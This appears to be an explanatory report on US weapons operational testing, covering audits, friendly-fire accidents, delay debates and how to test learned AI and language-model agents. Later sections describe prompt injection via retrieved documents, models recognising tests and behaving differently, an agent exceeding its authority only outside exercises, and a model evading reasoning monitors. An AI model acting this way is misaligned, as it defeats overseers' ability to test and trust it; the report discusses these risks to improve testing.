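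According to Ding, GAO criticized tests on land at RCA's site in New Jersey, where testers could not fire real missiles and used a version of the system that differed from the one the fleet would get. Simulated attacks came from a predictable area, and events such as aircraft leaving the test area warned the crew that an attack was about to start. A test like that can't show how a crew would interpret an unexpected aircraft during a gunfight.

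GAO found that none of the six tests had put the equipment under realistic stress or used fully realistic tactics. In all six cases the service's testers drew conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and the testing office did not correct them. Every one of the office's reports to Congress that GAO reviewed contained incomplete or inaccurate statements, which consistently made the weapons and their tests look better. Congress had created the office to prevent this kind of reporting, though the office was new, had been short of staff, and had no permanent director until April 1985.

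### Sorting the failures

The table shows how well the evidence for each accident supports each explanation.

| Accident | Conditions never tested | Fault reported and not fixed | Crew and machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Strong: days of continuous running | Partial: Israeli users reported it, and the correction came a day late | Weak: crews did not know when to restart |
| Tornado, 2003 | Partial: nobody had tested whether operators could catch the computer's errors | Strong: operational tests had shown misclassification | Strong: the Army had taught crews to trust the system |
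| F/A-18, 2003 | Plausible: several radars interfering with one another | Uncertain: depends on whether the track was false | Strong: an order to prepare caused a launch |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Plausible: a surprised crew under stress | Weak: an engineer had objected, but no test finding is known | Strong: the crew misreported accurate data |

Ding traces all four to the same cause. The Pentagon usually fixed a system's requirements first and brought in users near the end, when changing the design was slow and expensive. Operational testing happens at that late stage, so even when it finds a bad display or a weak classification rule, it may have little effect. The Patriot fits this explanation well. Ding's evidence that involving users earlier would prevent accidents is weaker. It comes from flight-planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which worked well but was used in only one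 operation and did not control weapons.

Ding argues partly against the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly will sometimes fail in ways nobody can foresee. Ding replies that many of these faults were known or predictable. Hawley, one of his main sources on the Patriot, nevertheless calls the 2003 shootdowns normal accidents. He thinks specialists can predict the kinds of mistakes that people and automated systems will make together, but not when or how often they will occur.

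Testers did not need millions of ordinary flights to find such failures, so the rarity of these failures in the war is a weak excuse for missing them. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the first month of the war, and there were about 60 Patriot batteries, so the Defense Science Board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. No affordable test could measure a rate of two shootdowns in millions of observations. But the operational test in about 2006 often produced friendly-fire incidents, apparently because it put crews in confusing situations that were uncommon among those 41,000 flights.

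## Does independent testing delay weapons more than it improves them?

Independent testing seldom seems to be the main reason a weapon is late. In the testing office's own study of 115 late programmes, faults exposed by testing contributed to 87 of the delays, and problems running the tests contributed to 26. Critics can accept those figures and still object that the Pentagon makes troops wait too long while faults are fixed, because a flawed weapon now might be more useful to them than a sound one in three years.

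### The case for speed

The critics' case is easiest to see with software. A commercial firm can change a program every week and run automatic tests on each change before releasing it. The Pentagon has traditionally finished a system, then handed it to a separate organisation for one big trial. That order suits a tank, whose design stays much the same once production starts. With software, the developers may have replaced the tested version before the test report comes out.

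*Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019) made this argument for the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. Its recommendation on testing, *Automated Testing and Evaluation* (Defense Innovation Board, 2019), calls operational testing a "tailgate process" that begins after development ends and holds up useful software. Meanwhile, troops keep old software that may work badly or be open to attack. The board wanted developers to test continuously, with users, and to release new versions in weeks. One of its working groups advised the testing office to use data that programmes already collect and to stop asking for separate one-time software tests except in specific circumstances.

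The board expected tests to become deeper as releases became faster, and it wanted safety-critical software in machines tested in representative physical and simulated conditions. It also cited an earlier analysis that found planned operational tests are generally too short to demonstrate reliability with statistical confidence. That is a fair criticism of operational testing at the end of development, though longer tests would also address it.

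Patt's *Too Critical to Fail* gives the F-35 as an example of software that the Pentagon treats as "a frozen, finished product". The aircraft's record only partly supports this, because a later attempt to update the software every six months introduced new faults. More automatic testing would probably have caught some of them, but removing the independent testers, who found many of them, would not have helped.

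Other critics emphasise the danger of having no weapon at all. Greenwalt (2024), a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, told a Senate subcommittee in *The State of the Defense Acquisition System, 2024* that the United States deployed its first nuclear submarines, intercontinental missiles and reconnaissance satellites in less than five years each. He said that none would have met today's criteria for effectiveness or suitability, but that the country could not have competed with the Soviet Union without them. Engineers later improved them through a series of small production runs. His more recent example is the MRAP, a heavily armoured truck that commanders needed at once. He called it an 80 per cent solution and said that thousands of Americans would have died unnecessarily if it had gone through the normal process.

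These examples count more against the procurement system as a whole than against the testing office. The law holds up only full-rate production, so a president today could still send a small number of unproven submarines to sea despite a critical report. By Greenwalt's own figures, much of the delay also occurs outside testing. He says that approving a weapon's requirements can take up to three years, budgeting more than three, and reaching a first contract more than two. Most of that time passes before there is a finished weapon to test.

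Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the argument into policy in a speech on 7 November 2025, transcribed in Rev's *Hegseth at National War College*. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. Acquisition risk is the chance of buying something that disappoints, and operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die because they lack the right equipment. Hegseth preferred an "85% solution" in soldiers' hands to a perfect one "endlessly undergoing testing". He had already cut the testing office's staff in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), where he wrote that the office's redundant functions were affecting the Pentagon's ability to deploy weapons quickly. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations supports his reasoning, arguing that falling behind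 China is now a greater danger than overspending.

It is hard to know whether a weapon is an 85 per cent solution. The soldiers who tried the IVAS headset in 2022 hit fewer targets with it than with their old equipment. If the Army had issued it widely then, both kinds of risk would have increased. A realistic test is one of the few ways to find out how much of a weapon works, and which parts don't, before troops depend on it.

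### Why programmes ran late

In 2011 the Pentagon reviewed 40 programmes with significant delays. Problems discovered during testing had delayed 37 of them, according to *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011), which quotes the official memo. Testing itself had delayed seven and was never the principal cause, ExecutiveGov reported. According to the memo, the problems had caused much longer delays than the tests.

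The testing office enlarged the study three years later. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) covers 115 programmes that were delayed by at least six months and had full-rate production decisions after 2000. Most were delayed for more than one reason, so the same programme can be counted in several rows of the table.

| Contributing cause | Programmes | Share of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found in developmental or operational tests | 87 | 76% |
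| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 | 53% |
| Problems in running the tests | 26 | 23% |

Many of the delays would have happened even without independent operational testing. All 26 programmes in the bottom row had at least one other cause of delay. Of the 87 in the top row, 38 had faults found only in developmental tests, 17 only in operational tests, and 32 in both. Operational tests therefore found faults in 49 programmes, and developmental tests had also found faults in most of those.

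The office had an obvious interest in this result. The 2011 memo is better evidence in that respect, because Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, and the testing director both signed it. GAO later called that review independent, which somewhat overstates its independence, since DOT&E's *FY14 Introduction* describes the 2011 study of delays as joint work by the two officials' organisations.

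The method is also biased in the testers' favour. It counts only time beyond the planned schedule as delay, so a programme that sets aside a year for its operational test and finishes on time records no delay, even though troops have waited a year. The study also counts the causes of delay without measuring how much time each one added, so a two-week wait for a target drone and a two-year redesign each count once. And whenever someone decided that a programme should stop to repair a fault, the study attributes the delay to the fault, though a critic would say that some of those repairs could have waited. Neither study assessed whether each repair was worth the time it took.

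The study also overstates the harm because a late production decision need not mean a late weapon. The longest delay on the list is 15 years, for the Patriot's PAC-3 version. It did not meet all its main requirements in its 2002 operational test, so the Pentagon put off the decision on full-rate production but kept buying missiles in two-year batches. The production decision for the Reaper drone slipped by more than seven years without affecting deliveries.

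### What the disputes cost

For *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), GAO asked the armed services which programmes had had significant disputes with the testing office between fiscal 2010 and 2014. The services named 42 of the 454 programmes that the office oversaw. They had every reason to report their grievances, so the low number suggests that significant disputes were uncommon, although it leaves out routine disagreements. Officials complained that the office took too long to approve test plans, and that its senior staff sometimes rejected plans its junior staff had accepted.

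The auditors examined ten of the worst disputes and found that the office had valid concerns in all ten. Three had large effects on cost or schedule. In one, the office wanted the Navy to test a destroyer's new radar and combat system on an unmanned ship, because firing realistic missiles at a crewed one is too dangerous. This would add an estimated $320 million to $470 million, though the Navy might recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment. In another, the Pentagon spent about $491 million on equipment for testing the F-35 and other systems against current electronic threats. Across 78 programmes that the office studied in 2011, however, operational testing added about 1 per cent to the cost on average.

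It can be hard to tell who is to blame for a delay, as with a combat helmet for the Marine Corps. Programme officials reported about 12 months of delay and $2 million in extra costs. Shortly before the trials, the testing office had introduced a standard test for helmets, which forced the Marines to change their procedures. The helmet failed its first test, partly because of the test methods, and passed a second in late 2011. Then a change in manufacturing weakened it, and it failed against small-arms fire in June 2012. The office blamed most of the delay on the manufacturing problem and on extra tests that the programme had chosen to run. The Marines still preferred the new helmet to the old one and put it into full production.

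Testing can also speed up deployment. The Army had failed several times to deploy an upgraded database for matching fingerprints and other biometric data. It had planned no operational test because the system had begun as an urgent project. Two military commands asked the testing office to step in, and the Army deployed the upgrade after a test in 2014. Programme officials said the office had helped them meet their schedule.

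### The December 2025 audit

By 2025 GAO's auditors were more interested in whether testing could help programmes move faster than in who had caused past delays. They compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the methods of leading companies. They read the binding policies of the Pentagon and the three military departments, studied documents from eight weapon programmes, visited three test organisations and interviewed officials.

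They looked for four practices in the policies. Testers should help shape a programme's buying strategy from the start, and they should test in repeated rounds while the design can still change. Testers should also have access to the maker's digital twin, a detailed computer model that engineers update to match the real product, and to the linked design and test data behind it. Users should give feedback throughout. The policies for software programmes and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but the policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, largely left them out.

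Officials from nearly half of the programmes said they had not asked testers for advice when writing their strategies. Air Force testers said they had sometimes needed an extra year of negotiations to get data and models from a contractor, because the original contract did not include them. Testers at one Air Force centre had historically not shared their findings until they had signed the final report, so engineers learned of faults late. The way the Pentagon tests does delay weapons, but involving testers earlier could remove much of that delay without making any test easier.

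The audit doesn't show how much time the four practices would save. It assessed what policies required, and the Pentagon asked for an estimate of costs and savings but didn't get one. The companies used as models also don't have to prove that their products work while an enemy is jamming them.

GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon and the services fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. The Army and Air Force accepted all of theirs, though the Air Force said its existing policy was sufficient for two of them. The Navy rejected the proposal for formal agreements on continuing user feedback because its policy was already to have programmes consult fleet operators. GAO reported that all 13 were still open as of March 2026. Its updated list keeps the same totals but swaps the positions of the Pentagon and the Air Force. The Pentagon did not expect to finish some of the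 policy changes until January 2028.

The Pentagon and the Navy also complained that GAO's draft unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that it had not meant to, and clarified that delays have several causes, including technical problems discovered late. The Pentagon sent its complaint in November 2025, the same month Hegseth promised to remove "excessive testing oversight".

### Combat as the test

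If the Pentagon fields a weapon before anyone has tried it realistically, its first realistic test is combat. Combat does reveal things that a test range can't, because the enemy doesn't follow a script and units use their equipment in ways nobody planned. In 1991, Patriot batteries ran for days at a time, which exposed a clock fault that testing had missed.

Combat is much worse than testing at measuring how well a weapon works. Nobody controls the conditions or chooses the number of trials, and often nobody records what the target was doing. The success rate that the Army gave the Patriot in 1991, for example, was unsupported. Combat also tests a weapon only against the enemy being fought. In 2003 the Patriot did well against simple Iraqi missiles, as DOT&E noted its operational test had predicted, but the Army learned little from this about harder targets. The Patriot also mistakenly shot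 down two allied aircraft in that war, killing three airmen, whereas in a test the aircraft would have been simulated.

Some questions, such as how well a ship withstands an explosion, are too important to leave to combat. The Navy and the testing office disagreed for years over the shock trial of the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, in which the Navy sets off an explosive charge underwater near the ship to see what breaks. The Navy first wanted to test the next carrier instead, then offered to test the Ford after its first deployment. According to GAO, testing before deployment could delay the ship by one to six months, while waiting for the next carrier would put off the discovery of any weakness by five to seven years.

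Waiting can kill people too, as the MRAP example shows. Suppose an army is losing soldiers to roadside bombs, and a new vehicle would save ten lives a month if it worked. The commander thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of working, but a realistic test would take six months.

Expected cost of waiting = 0.8 × 10 × 6 = 48 lives

Expected cost of fielding first = 0.2 × lives lost to a fault that the test would have caught

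Waiting is better only if such a fault would kill more than 240 people (48 ÷ 0.2) before anyone corrected it. A fault in a truck is unlikely to kill that many, so the army should send the vehicles now and test some of them at the same time.

In peacetime, the six-month wait leads to deaths only if a war starts during it, but a fault that peacetime use doesn't reveal will still be there when war comes. Hegseth's argument is therefore strongest for fairly simple equipment in a war already under way. It is weaker for a complicated system that the Pentagon buys years ahead, especially one whose failures can kill the wrong people, such as the airmen whom the Patriots shot down, who had no say in how much risk to accept.

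### What both sides want

Nearly everyone wants testing to start earlier and continue for longer. Hegseth called testing "early and often" essential at certain stages. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) recommended continuous development and testing. Under guidance from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, software programmes should involve testers throughout and automate what they can. Two former directors of the testing office, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), also accept in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that testing has to change. The paper version, *The DoD’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, proposes counting sound evidence from developmental tests towards operational findings earlier, while keeping the tests rigorous and independent.

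With the imaginary drone detector, for example, soldiers would take a prototype into the woods in the first year, when switching to a bigger battery is still cheap. Engineers and operational testers would share the data. After every software update, a computer would replay hundreds of recordings of drones and crows to check that nothing had got worse. The independent trial at the end could then be shorter, because it would only have to test what was still in doubt.

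Independent testing would still be necessary even with automatic tests, because an automatic test checks only what someone thought to include. Nobody writing tests for the Army's intelligence software would have thought of the barbed wire between its two halves.

The remaining disagreement is about who decides whether the evidence is good enough, and whether anything has to wait for that decision. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published in November 2025 under the Pentagon's new name, promises fewer "bureaucratic test managers" and more "actual testers", and returns oversight of most programmes to the services. More testers, ranges and equipment would address a cause of delay that the 2014 study documented. Sixteen of its 43 Navy programmes had trouble running their tests, often because ships or targets weren't available. The same evidence gives less support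 for returning oversight to the services, which also revives the arrangement Congress rejected in 1983, when each service judged its own weapons.

The new policy also aims to let programmes replace components without requalifying the whole system, according to GovWin IQ's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes*. That is sensible for many parts, and repeating every test would waste months. But someone has to decide which changes are minor, and a change in manufacturing weakened the Marines' helmet after it had passed its test.

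## What changes when software learns its behaviour from data?

Testers can conclude less from a trial of learned software than from a trial of software that engineers wrote line by line. Learned software has no written rules for them to check, so good results in one set of conditions are weaker evidence of how it will perform in another. Those results may also no longer apply once the software is retrained.

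A program could examine video from a drone and label each vehicle as a tank, a truck or a car. Its developers might train it on 200,000 labelled photographs, correcting its mistakes until it made few. An analyst could use the program to search hours of video, and an attack drone could use it to choose a target without human approval.

### No written rule to check

When ordinary software gives a wrong answer, engineers can usually trace it to the instructions that produced it. The inquiry into the Tornado shootdown, for example, examined the Patriot's criteria and found them too broad. Nobody could do that with a recogniser that had labelled a school bus as a tank, because its "criteria" are parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that an image model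 may have hundreds of millions of parameters, generally with no straightforward meaning.

The specification is incomplete as well. The Army can require the recogniser to find 95 per cent of tanks, but it can't describe how every tank looks from above, at dusk, half hidden by a barn. If it could, engineers might not need to train a model. The model learns from photographs instead, and it may also learn features of them that have nothing to do with tanks. Suppose most of the tanks were photographed on muddy training grounds and most of the cars on paved roads. A recogniser could then score well by telling mud from tarmac, and test photographs from the same places wouldn't reveal the problem.

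Testers of ordinary software save work by grouping similar inputs and trying a few from each group. This shortcut is riskier with a recogniser, which may label a tank correctly in one video frame and as a truck in the next, after the drone has moved a metre. The guidebook lists this sensitivity to small changes among the reasons comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It also lists unpredictable outputs, opaque models, the number of parameters and the complicated influence of the training data.

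The guidebook recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof, as a complement to physical tests. Engineers can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label a model gives to a particular image. Such a proof covers only slight variations on images that somebody has already checked, so it offers little help with recognising a tank under an unfamiliar camouflage net.

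AI that follows only hand-written rules is outside the guidebook's scope, because for a tester it is "just software".

### When the field differs from the test

A recogniser's error rate depends on where the vehicles are. The invented figures below describe one recogniser whose error rate within each setting stays the same throughout.

| Setting | Vehicles labelled wrongly | Share of test images | Share of vehicles in the war |
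|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 2% | 90% | 20% |
| Towns | 10% | 9% | 40% |
| Snow or camouflage netting | 40% | 1% | 40% |

The overall error rate is the error rate in each setting, multiplied by how common that setting is, and added up:

Error rate in the test = (0.90 × 2%) + (0.09 × 10%) + (0.01 × 40%) = 3.1%

Error rate in the war = (0.20 × 2%) + (0.40 × 10%) + (0.40 × 40%) = 20.4%

This is called distribution shift. A tester who knows the operational profile, meaning the conditions the recogniser will encounter and how often each will occur, can correct for the shift by reweighting the results. But reweighting needs enough images from every setting, and a test set of 1,000 would contain only ten of snow or netting. Reweighting also can't account for a setting that nobody listed, such as smoke from a burning refinery. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of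 Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that black-box components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

Deception is worse, because the enemy chooses the conditions. An army that discovers that the recogniser does badly on tanks under nets will put nets over all its tanks, and the error rate for tanks will be close to 40 per cent, whatever the average was. Armies have always used camouflage and decoys to fool people, but a learned model can also fail on patterns that wouldn't fool a person. An enemy who recovers a recogniser from a crashed drone could test thousands of painted patterns on a computer and paint the most effective one on real vehicles.

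A recogniser therefore has no single error rate against an intelligent opponent. A test report would have to describe what the opposing team tried, how much it knew about the model and how long it had to find a weakness.

### Accurate parts and failed missions

Even a correct error rate for the recogniser doesn't show how well a unit will do with it. Suppose it labels 95 per cent of tanks correctly and mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. In a test set that is half tanks, 98 per cent of the vehicles it labels as tanks really are tanks. Now send it to watch a road where 1,000 vehicles pass and only ten are tanks:

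Tanks labelled as tanks = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

Other vehicles labelled as tanks = 0.02 × 990 = 19.8

Share of "tanks" that are real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) = 32%

An analyst can dismiss twenty false alarms. An autonomous weapon that acted on every label would attack about twenty of the wrong vehicles.

If a drone checks its target three times before it fires, its errors aren't likely to be independent, because a farm truck with a long pipe on its roof will probably still resemble a tank a second later. The chance of three errors in a row is therefore likely to be higher than 0.02³, or eight in a million, which assumes independence. Copies of the model also share its weaknesses, so a hundred drones with the same software might all make the same mistake about that truck, while a hundred gunners would not.

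*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. It recommends that programme offices, testers and operators keep revising the measures together. It also recommends that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that cause new testing problems, so that testers don't encounter "hidden AI". A tester who doesn't know that a camera contains a learned model has no reason to check the photographs it was trained on.

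### Each retraining makes a new version

Suppose the recogniser gets 500 of 10,000 test images wrong. The developers add photographs of snow and retrain it, and it now gets 480 wrong. The new version might have corrected 320 of the old mistakes and made 300 new ones. If the new mistakes include most of the ambulances, the new version is worse, even though it makes fewer mistakes in total.

Retraining a recogniser can alter any of its parameters, so testers can't safely assume that any part of its behaviour is unchanged. An operational verdict on the old version therefore doesn't automatically apply to the retrained one. Updates to ordinary software can also break things that used to work, as the F-35's did repeatedly, but engineers can often confine a change to one part of the code and concentrate their tests there.

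The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) warned the Air Force about this mismatch before the 2025 guidebooks. According to Federal News Network's account of the study, the service's test infrastructure was designed to examine physical weapons at set points before fielding. The study endorsed an earlier national commission's call to make testing a continuous part of development, deployment and maintenance, and to monitor systems while they operate. It also recommended a senior official for AI testing who would report to the Secretary of the Air Force.

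Rerunning the stored images after each retraining is cheap. A field trial with troops and vehicles costs far more, so nobody will repeat one in full every time. The Pentagon could instead forbid retraining once the operational test is over, so that the test's verdict would still apply to the version in use. However, the enemy could still change its camouflage, which would gradually make the frozen recogniser less useful.

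### Which older practices still work

Trials with ordinary users matter at least as much as before. Testing the recogniser on a set of photographs can't show whether analysts check its labels or simply accept them, as Patriot crews accepted the computer's classifications. The autonomous systems guidebook says that when no operator is left to catch mistakes, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

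Independence also becomes more important, because a recogniser trained on the test images may score well only by memorising them. An independent tester needs images that the developer has never had, preferably from other places and seasons. The opposing force should also be independent, because a team that works for the developer has little reason to look for the paint pattern that makes the recogniser fail worst.

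One advantage of uncrewed systems, according to CNAS, is that they put fewer lives at risk during a trial. The Pentagon could therefore revise safety rules it wrote with crewed vehicles in mind, and testers might then push a drone into situations they would never allow with a pilot aboard.

Both guidebooks also discuss runtime assurance, in which a simpler, well-tested program monitors the learned one and can override it. The simpler program could stop the drone from firing outside a marked area or after a set time. It couldn't confirm that the vehicle in the picture is a tank, since engineers who could write a dependable rule for that would have used it instead of a learned program.

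The autonomous systems guidebook also recommends assurance cases. An assurance case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting them. For the recogniser, the claim might be that it will mistake no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank in daylight in a particular desert. The evidence would come from image tests and field trials. The argument would need to explain why the vehicles, weather and enemy in those trials were similar enough to those in that desert. Readers can then see which assumptions to challenge, which is harder when the verdict is a single word such as "effective". These guidebooks are advisory, unlike the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which is binding.

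### Language-model agents in command systems

A recogniser returns a label for an image, whereas a language-model agent works towards a goal through many steps, and may search databases, run other programs, keep notes and hand tasks to other agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. In its announcement, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

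In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues examined whether existing methods can support such a promise. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 mainly American, British and NATO documents and identified eight assumptions behind them. They argue that AI agents weaken all eight.

One assumption is that testers know what information the system will receive. Suppose an agent tracks the ships near a fleet and chooses which radars and sonars to consult. If the testers change the scenario, the agent may also change its sources, and they can't easily tell which change made the tracking worse. An enemy can also exploit the agent's freedom to choose its sources. If the agent uses a language model, the enemy can plant instructions in a document the agent is likely to retrieve, and the model may follow them as if they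 were orders.

Grouping similar cases becomes even riskier. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main force an hour before it attacks. A tester who groups both as "reassign a unit" and tests only the harmless transfer will miss the dangerous one.

An agent's behaviour can also change without retraining. In the fleet example, the agent passes its notes to the next watch, including inferences that the new officer can't distinguish from observations. After a month, those notes may have changed how the agent behaves, even though the software version is the same and nothing has triggered a new test. Wiping the notes would keep the old test results relevant, but the agent would lose the continuity the fleet wanted from it.

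Requiring an officer to approve each proposal only partly solves the problem. Approval rates rise both when an agent becomes more reliable and when officers stop reading its proposals, so a rising rate alone doesn't show that the agent has improved. The paper recommends recording which proposals officers reject, and why.

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims by defining a limited role for the agent, examining every step it takes as well as its final answer, and measuring how much its results vary between identical runs. Separate software could block serious actions that break a written rule. A second language model could grade the steps cheaply, but it needs testing too. In one experiment the paper cites, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

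The paper contains no experiments. Most of the problems it describes are inferences from published methods and the general properties of agents, and classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The paper is better evidence about which assumptions testers should check than about how often those assumptions fail.

### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI's language model GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists this among the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) described similar behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, another AI company.

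Soldiers in an operational test also know they are being tested, and the crews in the Aegis trials could even tell when an attack was coming. But testers understand roughly how a warning affects a crew, and they can remove an obvious cue. With a language model, testers may not know what the cue is. It could be a file name or a suspiciously tidy scenario.

If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, extra trials won't show how it behaves in real operations. For example, an agent that exceeded its authority in 2 per cent of real operations, but never in anything that resembled an exercise, would still have a perfect record after ten thousand exercises.

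Awareness of being tested doesn't prove that a model behaves differently, though. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the scenario. It says that metagaming isn't harmful in itself, but that a model would need it to get around monitoring and that it may not stay visible in the model's written reasoning. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors of that reasoning, so testers can't rely on reading a model's reasoning.

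Testers can compare what an agent does with and without suspected cues that it is being tested, and its record in exercises with its record in service. A headquarters could test a planning assistant by replaying real message traffic to it on an ordinary working day. This is much harder with an agent that controls weapons, because the testers would have to make a harmless exercise look exactly like a war to the agent. The vehicle recogniser doesn't raise this problem, because distribution shift is a sufficient explanation if it does better on test photographs than on real ones.

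### Too unreliable, or ready in stages?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February 2026 that the most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the guardrails such weapons need did not yet exist (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). But he also thought the weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work on their reliability.

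The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes" and threatened to end the partnership if the company refused. But Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The dispute was therefore partly about who should set the limits. Anthropic repeated its claim about reliability in March, after the government had penalised the company (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

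Amodei's statement included no test results, but it deserves some weight because Anthropic knows its models better than outsiders do and was putting government business at risk. The statement applies to general-purpose models, however, and doesn't settle whether a small recogniser could do one job well enough. Models have also improved since February, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as updated in September, cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

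Staged fielding allows a system to be used before tests have settled every question. Richard and colleagues suggest treating the decision to field a system as ongoing, specifying when the evidence expires, and naming who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The recogniser might first label recorded video, then help analysts with live video, then propose targets for an operator to approve. A drone would attack on its own only after those stages, and at first only where there are no civilian vehicles. Retraining the recogniser, or moving it from desert to snow, would send it back a stage.

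This would provide evidence from real conditions, which no collection of photographs can fully reproduce. But an operator who sees only the proposed targets won't notice the tanks that the recogniser missed, unless someone also reviews the full video. The operator may approve proposals out of habit, and an enemy may save its best deception for a war. Early success can also make people complacent, as Hawley thinks it did with the Patriot. Staging works best when early mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. An attack on the wrong vehicle does serious harm, and the mistake is hard to see if the drone destroys the evidence along with itself.

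## How many trials would show that an autonomous weapon is reliable enough?

Testers would need 2,995 trials without an error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target no more than once in 1,000 engagements. The initial operational test of the F-35 fighter included 75 live weapon events. Testers can manage with fewer live trials, but all the ways of doing so have drawbacks.

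### The zero-failure formula

If a weapon succeeds in each trial with probability *R*, and no trial affects another, the chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is *R*ⁿ. A weapon with a reliability of 0.9 passes ten trials in a row about 35 per cent of the time, so ten straight successes are weak evidence that a weapon's reliability is above 0.9.

For confidence *C*, testers need enough trials that a weapon whose reliability is only *R* would pass with a probability of 1 − *C* or less:

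*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(*R*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Since ln(*R*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

With *C* at 0.95 and *R* at 0.99, the right-hand side is 298.07, so testers need 299 trials. If they allow one failure, they add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none and find the smallest *n* that satisfies *R*ⁿ + *n*(1 − *R*)*R*ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − *C*.

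| Reliability to show | Errors allowed in use | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of flawless trials is three divided by the error rate.

Testers have to choose the number of permitted failures before they start. If they plan to require 299 flawless trials but extend the test to 473 trials after seeing one failure, a weapon with a reliability of exactly 0.99 will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time. Their real confidence is therefore about 92 per cent.

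The test also rejects many good weapons. A weapon that makes an error once in 2,000 engagements has half the error rate that the 1-in-1,000 standard allows, but it would complete 2,995 trials without an error only 22 per cent of the time. A weapon with a tenth of the allowed error rate would still fail about one test in four.

### One wrong target in 1,000

Each time an attack drone looking for tanks meets a vehicle, for example, it either attacks or moves on, and either choice counts as one engagement. An error is an attack on anything that isn't a legitimate target. A drone that never fired would pass a test that counted only these errors, so the Army would need a separate standard for missed tanks.

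Even if the F-35's 75 live weapon events had been identical trials and all had succeeded, they would have shown a reliability of only 96 per cent, or up to one error in 25. The Army would need 40 test programmes of that size to reach 2,995 trials. The 51 simulated battles that decided the Sergeant York's fate would have shown a reliability of 94 per cent at best.

Some questions can be answered without live shots, though. To test how the drone selects targets, the Army can fly it unarmed and record what it would have attacked. Running 2,995 engagements at 20 a day would take about 150 days, which is expensive but possible. It would be harder to arrange that many different situations, with the right mix of tanks, farm trucks, ambulances, weather and smoke.

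Even a drone that meets the standard will make mistakes. If it makes one error per 1,000 engagements, an army that uses it 10,000 times should expect about ten attacks on the wrong target.

### What the formula assumes

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent, testers sample them from the true operational profile, and the weapon stays the same throughout.

Independence fails when many engagements share the same conditions. Suppose the Army collects 3,000 engagements by flying the drone past 100 vehicles a day for 30 days. Vehicles on the same day share the same light, dust and scenery, so their results tend to agree. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With a modest correlation of 0.1:

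Effective number of trials = 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 275

The Army would have roughly a tenth of the evidence it thought it had.

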